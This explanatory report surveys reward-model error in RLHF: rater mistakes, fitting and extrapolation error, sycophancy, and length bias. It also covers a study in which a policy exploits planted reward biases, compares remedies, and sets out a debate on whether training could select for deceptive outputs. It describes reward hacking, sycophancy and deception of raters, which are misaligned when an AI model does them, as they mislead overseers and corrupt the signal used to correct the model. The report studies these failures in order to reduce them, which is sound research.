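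The final model still disagreed with 26% of the human labels. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the model matched the raters' ranking, but on only 34% of the pairs where both reversed it. Many of the labels that the reward model failed to reproduce may therefore have been mistakes or close calls, which suggests that a reward model doesn't always learn its raters' mistakes.

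#### Sycophancy before preference training

Some sycophancy appears before any reward model is used. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of openly available models, from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and preference optimization to release. Different earlier studies had traced sycophancy to each of these stages. Yao and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes partly from counting how often a model changes its answer, which doesn't separate the influence of the user's claim from how firmly the model held its original answer.

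Suppose the correct answer leads a wrong one by 1.0 in log-odds before post-training and by 3.0 after it. If a user's claim reduces that lead by the same 1.5 in both models, only the earlier model changes its answer.

Measuring the pull and the lead separately revealed two behaviours with different origins. Every pretrained model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable source. Pretrained models largely did not give up a stated answer when the user objected, but every later version did so more than its pretrained ancestor. Some of these later versions had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference optimization, so preference labels can't be the only source of this behaviour either.

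### Planting a bias

Tracing a natural bias is difficult because a reward model has many biases, and they tend to occur together. An answer that flatters the user may also be longer and more confident. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding a bias of their own to a reward. In rubric-based training, a language model acting as a judge scores each output against a written list of criteria. They used

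training reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the output and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, warm closing phrases, praise of the answer by the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. They trained a four-billion-parameter policy with each bias on two tasks, instruction following and health questions.

Planting the bias makes it possible to trace its effects in two ways. First, the training reward minus the clean score is exactly the bonus, so an average difference of 0.1 means that 20% of outputs had the feature. Second, a run without the bonus shows what the same training would otherwise have done. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the reward difference had become noticeable and the feature was common among top-scoring outputs. The odds ratio below is the odds of finding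 the feature in successful outputs divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones, over the first 60 training steps.

| Task | Planted bias | Exploitation began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
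| Instructions | Warm closing | Not exploited | – | – |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Warm closing | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | Three-part format | Not exploited | – | – |

The policy exploited six of the eight planted biases. Wang and colleagues think that it missed the other two because those features are rare on those tasks, and that longer training might have uncovered them. The absence of a bias from a policy therefore doesn't show that the bias was absent from the reward it was trained on. Self-praise took longest to appear on both tasks and led to the lowest benchmark scores.

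Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany good work, because training then reinforces the two together and the feature becomes common enough to exploit. The results in the table fit this explanation within each task. However, when they repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format bias on instructions began much later than the word bias on health questions with both bonuses, despite having a higher odds ratio. The odds ratio may be useful only for comparing biases on the same task.

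Features that were harder to produce seemed to spread more slowly after discovery. When prompted directly for each feature, the untrained policy produced the three-part format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The three-part format also spread the slowest, with its share taking about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

The clean judge may have biases of its own, so the method attributes only the planted part of the error. Two of the researchers checked its scores by hand and differed from them by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study also used no reward model trained on labels, and instead added the planted bias directly to the reward, as if a reward model had reproduced a rater error perfectly. To follow a bias through reward learning as well, researchers would have to plant it in the labels and then train a reward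 model on them.

### Length bias

A preference for length is harder to attribute to rater error than sycophancy is, because people often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found that the scores a reward model trained on HH-RLHF gave to 4,000 outputs rose strongly with length. That doesn't establish an error, since the longer outputs may have been better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions whether a reward model's scores should be completely uncorrelated with length, since people often favour detailed answers.

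Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs of answers for each feature, with one answer rewritten to exaggerate the feature and little else changed. These pairs help separate raters' taste for a feature from a reward model's overuse of that taste. They also examined a sample of the labels used to train the reward models.

The reward models' preference for lists seems to come from the raters. When only one answer in a training pair had a list, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models preferred lists about as often as people did and disagreed with them on only 12.6% of pairs. The training labels favoured jargon only slightly, 54.4% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the rewritten jargon pairs, so most of that error must have arisen after the labelling.

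Length fell between these two, with substantial disagreement but less than for jargon. Across the study's five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had therefore exaggerated patterns in their data, though the study can't show whether the cause was too few labels or the unfamiliarity of the rewritten answers.

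Raters contribute to length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that raters choose longer answers disproportionately often, and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew of this kind. It also cites a test of two methods for removing length bias. Both made the reward model less accurate overall at predicting preferences, and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. The methods had removed some of the raters' real preferences along with the bias.

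Maths problems allow a test of length bias that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. A reward model without length bias would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model performed at chance when the correct answer was short but usually picked it when it was long. Several newer models picked the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long.

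Raters' preference for long answers can't explain a penalty on length. According to Fein and colleagues, the developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and such curation can overcorrect. If the curated labels favoured short answers too strongly, the penalty is part of h − q. If the labels were sound but the reward models generalised too broadly from them, penalising correct answers nearly three times as long as the alternative, the penalty is extrapolation error.

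## Which remedies act on which error

Developers can respond to an overrated answer by buying more labels, finding better raters, training several reward models or keeping the policy closer to where it started. Each of these acts on a different part of the error:

| Remedy | Error it reduces | How it works | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | Fitting | Chance patterns and random mistakes average out | Rater, extrapolation |
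| Better or assisted raters | Rater | h moves closer to q | Extrapolation, most fitting |
| Averaging several reward models | The part of fitting and extrapolation error that differs between models | Independent errors cancel | Rater, and any other error the models share |
| Pessimistic scoring | The same part | Answers on which the models disagree get lower scores | Rater, and any other error the models share |
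| Fresh labels on the policy's outputs | Extrapolation, and fitting error on those outputs | Raters judge what the policy now produces | Rater |
| Tighter KL limit | None on any single answer; less extrapolation error on average | The policy gives fewer unfamiliar answers | Rater and fitting error on familiar answers |

### More labels from the same raters

More labels move f towards m, but with quickly diminishing returns. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the peak quality of the optimized outputs grew only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

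A larger reward model might give the same protection, but it would not reduce rater error. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whether the low loss came from more parameters or more data, and they found weak evidence for this. But the loss measures only how well the model predicts the raters' labels. If raters like flattery, a model that copies that preference more exactly has a lower loss.

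### Better raters

The relabelling tests in *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggest that tools can make raters more accurate, but tools can also introduce errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer far more often than people did, so a rater who defers to such a model may make fewer careless mistakes but favour sycophantic answers more often.

Developers can't tell from more accurate labelling how much better the final policy will be. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, come closer to answering that by training the policy directly on comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO). A small language model, standing in for fallible people, wrote the example answers that a larger model first learned to imitate. A classifier built on the same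 small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers. The tasks were maths problems, database queries and safe instruction following.

Several rounds of DPO improved the larger model little or not at all beyond what it had learned from the examples, and sometimes made it worse. On the maths task, Ye and colleagues then replaced the classifier with an oracle that checked answers against the known solution and always chose the better one. With the oracle, DPO improved the model even though the model had started from the same flawed examples, so the classifier's unreliable comparisons had been a large part of the problem.

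Because the oracle removes random and systematic mistakes together, this result is an upper limit on what better raters could achieve. It doesn't predict how much a training course or an extra ten minutes per answer would help. The classifier was also an unusual rater, because it had learned to tell reference answers from the output of partly trained small models but had to compare two answers by a larger model in the experiment. Some of its mistakes may have been extrapolation errors of its own, though they count as rater error here because the classifier served as the rater.

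### Using unreliable comparisons differently

When better raters aren't available, developers can change what they do with the comparisons. Ye and colleagues propose iterative label refinement, which uses the comparisons to repair the example answers:

1. Train a model to imitate the example answers.
2. Have the model write an alternative to each example.
3. Ask the rater which of the two is better, and replace the example if the alternative wins.
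4. Train a new model on the revised examples, and repeat.

Refinement improved the model more than DPO did in all four settings where a small model supervised a larger one. It also did better than DPO when people working under time limits wrote the examples and made the comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model. When supervision was reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

Refinement can work with poor comparisons because a model trained on flawed examples is often more accurate than whoever wrote them, as Ye and colleagues found on every task. Suppose 50% of the examples and 60% of the model's alternatives are correct, with independent mistakes. Both answers are then correct in 30% of pairs, and exactly one is correct in another 50%. A rater who picks the correct answer in 70% of those latter pairs raises the share of correct examples from 50% to 65%. Even a coin flip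 would raise it to 55%. But a rater who is fooled by persuasive wrong answers, and picks the correct one only 30% of the time, lowers it to 45%.

Refinement doesn't reduce rater error, but it seems to limit the damage, because one wrong comparison puts one bad example into a large dataset, and the new model learns to imitate the whole dataset. A policy that maximizes a score learned from the same comparisons would instead move towards the kinds of answers the rater overrates most.

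### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a multiple λ of the variance between the models. The last two are pessimistic, since a single low score can pull down the result.

Suppose five reward models score a good answer 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. They score a slick answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.7, and the 3.7 comes from a faulty model.

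| Rule | Good answer | Slick answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.90 | Slick |
| Lowest score | 0.70 | 0.10 | Good |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | 0.80 | −0.08 | Good |

If all five models had the same fault and scored the slick answer about 3.7, every rule would choose it.

With best-of-n, all three rules produced higher final gold scores than single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

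These gains also appeared with larger reward models and with different amounts of training data. Ensembles take fairly little compute to train, because developers can fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model, while a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained model.

The gains in this experiment can't be traced to a single type of error. Rater error was zero because a gold model supplied the labels. The five reward models were trained on the same labels and differed only in their random seeds, so the ensemble could only have removed error that varied between seeds. That may include both fitting error and inconsistent scores for unfamiliar answers.

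According to the summary in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles help more when their members already differ before being fine-tuned as reward models than when they differ only in the fine-tuning. But some faults were still common to every member, and a policy could exploit them. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensemble differed only in the fine-tuning, so it was of the less useful kind.

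#### How much correlated models add

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* works out how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of extra models. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging this many independent models would:

effective number of models = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and a hundred to 1.98, and the figure never exceeds two however many models are added.

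The paper then asks what this means for a search over K candidate answers. Let v be the variance of the error in the ensemble's average score. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the answer with the highest average score is overrated in expectation by at most

√(2v × log K)

plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so doesn't affect the choice. For K = 12,500, the largest search that Coste and colleagues ran, the bound works out as follows when each model's error has a variance of 1:

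| Reward models | Correlation of errors | Bound on overrating |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 4.3 |
| Five | 0 | 1.9 |
| Five | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 3.1 |

Making the five models' errors independent would lower the bound by 1.5, while adding more equally correlated models would lower it by at most 0.3. The assumption about tails matters because a reward model that is nearly always right but greatly overrates one answer in a million has a small variance and a heavy tail.

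Pessimistic scoring lowers a score when the models disagree, so it can't help with an error they all share. Models that learn from the same raters are likely to share rater error, because each model that learns its labels well also learns the raters' mistakes.

### Fresh labels on the policy's outputs

Fresh labels act directly on extrapolation error by making unfamiliar outputs familiar. (Reweighting the old labels, as Ackermann and colleagues did, has the same aim but can't supply judgments that nobody made.) Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula, in which moving the policy a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) gains d × (α − β × log d) in gold reward, to predict how much repeated rounds of labelling would help. Suppose developers stop k times at equal intervals, each time collecting labels on the current policy's outputs and training a new reward model.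 Every round covers a distance of d/k, so the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) = d × (α − β × log d) + β × d × log k

Using k rounds gains β × d × log k more than using one. If α is 1, β is 0.4 and d is 6, a single round is already past its peak and gains 1.70. Two rounds gain 3.36 and four gain 5.03, because each doubling of the rounds adds 1.66.

The two main assumptions behind this prediction are that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. The first means that each new reward model is as good on its own starting policy as the original was on the reference policy. Gao and colleagues had some support for the second, because without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grew at a roughly constant rate.

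The formula can't hold for very large k, since the predicted reward would then grow without limit. It probably fails near the starting point of optimization, which is where all the optimization would happen if there were many short rounds. If every round needs a full set of labels, four rounds use four times as many labels as one, so a fair comparison would give the single round the same total. The formula gives the gain in gold reward, which with human raters would be a gain in h. Even with fresh labels, true quality can be lower than the formula suggests if the policy moves towards outputs that raters overrate, as it would in the four-output example after raters had marked down D.

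Experiments with repeated feedback give mixed results, and none of those described here tests the formula. Continuing feedback let the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues recover from reward hacking, but 50 rounds of new labels didn't fix the behavior of the robots in Tien and colleagues' experiments. In the DPO experiments by Ye and colleagues, each round collected comparisons on new answers from the current model, which kept coverage as current as possible. The model still barely improved while the comparisons were unreliable. DPO trains no separate reward model, so the result doesn't carry over exactly, but it fits the view that new labels can't make up for poor judgment.

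### A tighter KL limit

A KL penalty reduces the average extrapolation error without changing the reward model's scores, by keeping the policy's answers similar to those in the labelled data. It also prevents some real improvement. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward at the same divergence than those trained without one, but gold reward did not measurably increase, so the gap between the two scores grew.

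How tight the limit should be depends on the quality of the comparisons. When Ye and colleagues used the oracle, weaker penalties always gave better results, and the models that moved furthest tended to improve most. With the unreliable classifier, weak penalties led to overoptimization, and only a narrow range of stronger ones helped. But a strong penalty also kept the model from moving far enough to unlearn the mistakes it had picked up from flawed examples. A developer with a poor starting model and poor raters may find no penalty strength that works well.

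Limiting how far the policy moves in each step may work better than limiting its total distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues' training algorithm discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty for distance from the initial policy, and they say they don't know why. The ablation by Ackermann and colleagues is consistent with this, since most of their improvement came from measuring the penalty from a newer policy.

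### Why the largest error may not do the most harm

It would be natural to measure the three errors and start with the biggest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives reasons to doubt that plan. It studies policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, which raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average. In the simplest case, where the policy can adjust each answer separately, an answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) grows at the rate

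probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

A common answer that is slightly above average can therefore grow faster than an excellent but rare one.

Suppose the best answer has a quality of 1 and the policy gives it 1% of the time. A mediocre answer has a quality of 0.6 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a quality of 0. With perfectly accurate rewards, the average reward is 0.19. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.123, about fifteen times faster than the best answer's rate of 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.008. The paper proves that a policy can stall near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time before it finds the best one.

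Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0. The average score falls to 0.01, the mediocre answer's logit starts to shrink slightly, and the best answer's logit grows fastest, so an error of 0.6 on nearly a third of all outputs has helped. A smaller error can still do harm. Suppose the mediocre answer keeps its correct score, but another 30% of outputs, worth 0, get a score of 0.5. The logit of those worthless outputs then grows about seven times as fast as the best answer's.

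If an answer's mistaken score is below the policy's initial average, training generally won't raise the answer's probability, so the mistake does little harm unless the answer was actually the best.

Errors on very rare answers, where extrapolation error is largest, can also be harmless for a while. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, as in the paper's model, every answer's feature vector has length 1, and the reward model is wrong only about a set of rare answers. If the set's initial probability is below about 1 in 2 million, the policy is guaranteed to stay within 1 percentage point of the policy that correct rewards would produce for one unit of training time. For two units, the guarantee requires an initial probability below about 1 in 49 billion.

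So an enormous error on rare answers may have no effect in a short training run but dominate the policy's output in a long one. This is consistent with the earlier example, where rare overrated answers made up nearly all of the output, because that example described the endpoint of training. Best-of-n with a very large n could also find such answers immediately.

The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model, but the paper also tests its ideas on language models. It adjusts ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, for how much harm each wrong ranking would do in training. Across three model families, the adjusted measures usually predicted a language model's performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did. The correlation was sometimes weak, so developers can't yet rely on these measures to decide which error to fix.

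On tasks with automatic checkers, giving credit for partly correct answers can slow training if the initial policy is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. This can happen even though a designer might well regard partial credit as the more accurate reward.

### The dispute over priorities

Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether rater error is more dangerous than the reward model's fitting and extrapolation errors. Some find both kinds of error plausible and see no strong reason to rank one far above the other.

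Others consider reward-model failures mostly benign. Even a policy with limited capabilities can exploit a weak reward model, so the problem should appear early. It also makes the product worse, which gives companies a strong reason to fix it. Ordinary RLHF tends to correct the problem too, because raters see each new exploit and give it a low rating. The reward model only has to be right about what the current policy does, not about every possible output. On this view, a weak reward model means that developers need more labels, and larger language models already seem to need fewer.

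The reply accepts much of this for ordinary RLHF but disputes how many labels it would take. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, the number of labels could grow exponentially with task difficulty, whereas it might grow only linearly if the reward model generalized well. Explicit adversarial training, in which developers search for a model's failures and train on them, has left models vulnerable even with as much effort as is practical, and it isn't obvious why RLHF, which does the same thing by accident, would do better.

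The number of labels needed may also rise. RLHF may be cheap today because it mostly brings out abilities the language model already has. Training a model to do something better than any person can would take much longer, and the policy might exploit the reward model before enough new labels arrived. Developers under commercial pressure might then turn to cheaper, less reliable signals.

Another concern is that training rewards unwanted behaviour until an exploit is corrected. Later training may remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better. One proposed safeguard is to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint whenever raters find an exploit, retrain the reward model, and continue from there, so that the policy keeps nothing it learned from the faulty reward. This would require more labels, and the number of extra labels would measure how much the reward model's weakness matters.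 Opponents doubt that brief periods of exploitation change how a model generalizes, but both positions are conjectures.

The Atari results support the claim that fresh feedback can correct exploits, but the correction works only if raters recognize them. Because the opponents' argument that reward-model failures are benign relies on this correction, it also gives reason to worry about rater error. The argument is weakest on tasks too complex for people to judge.

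### The danger of copying raters faithfully

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a reward model could be deadly because it had learned its raters' judgments perfectly. People make systematic and predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings will predict those errors too. A system that perfectly maximized the predicted ratings would select the cases where people are most wrong. In this report's terms, fitting error and extrapolation error would both be zero, so f would equal h, and the policy would choose the outputs with the highest h whether or not q was high.

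*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue, examines this claim. One participant asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic, when it seems that we would only lose some value where it was wrong. The other answers that an approximation that is close everywhere is safe to optimize, but that human ratings are very far from what people want in many situations, and that strong optimization would find those situations.

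The dialogue uses everyday examples. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95% of the day in queues but remember the day as perhaps 30% queuing. People also give different answers about how happy they are when asked during an activity than when asked before or afterwards. These examples make it plausible that ratings and well-being diverge, but they are much milder than the claim they support. The participant who offers them says that modest optimization of such ratings wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction.

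The sceptical participant sees a separate danger in continuing feedback. Training suppresses the misleading outputs that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss, which over many rounds could select for increasingly skilful deception. Raters could instead score a fixed collection of descriptions that the policy did not help write. But the same participant then notices that developers would still have to train a policy against the resulting reward model, and the policy could exploit that model's mistakes. Fixed ratings therefore avoid selecting for misleading outputs during labelling but lead to more extrapolation error.

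The sceptic also suggests that a trillion varied examples of happy situations might specify happiness well enough to leave no important part of it open. The other participant agrees that an AI system could learn a good concept of happiness, and thinks that a system which pursued it might turn out all right. But training on ratings rewards whatever gets high ratings, so the system might understand happiness and still pursue the ratings.

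The argument is a reason for developers not to rely only on more labels, ensembles and fresh feedback, since at best these make the learned reward match the raters. The danger of a perfect match would depend on how large rater error becomes on the outputs that a very capable policy could find. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, which is consistent with the argument, but the answers were to reading questions and came from a model of about seven billion parameters.
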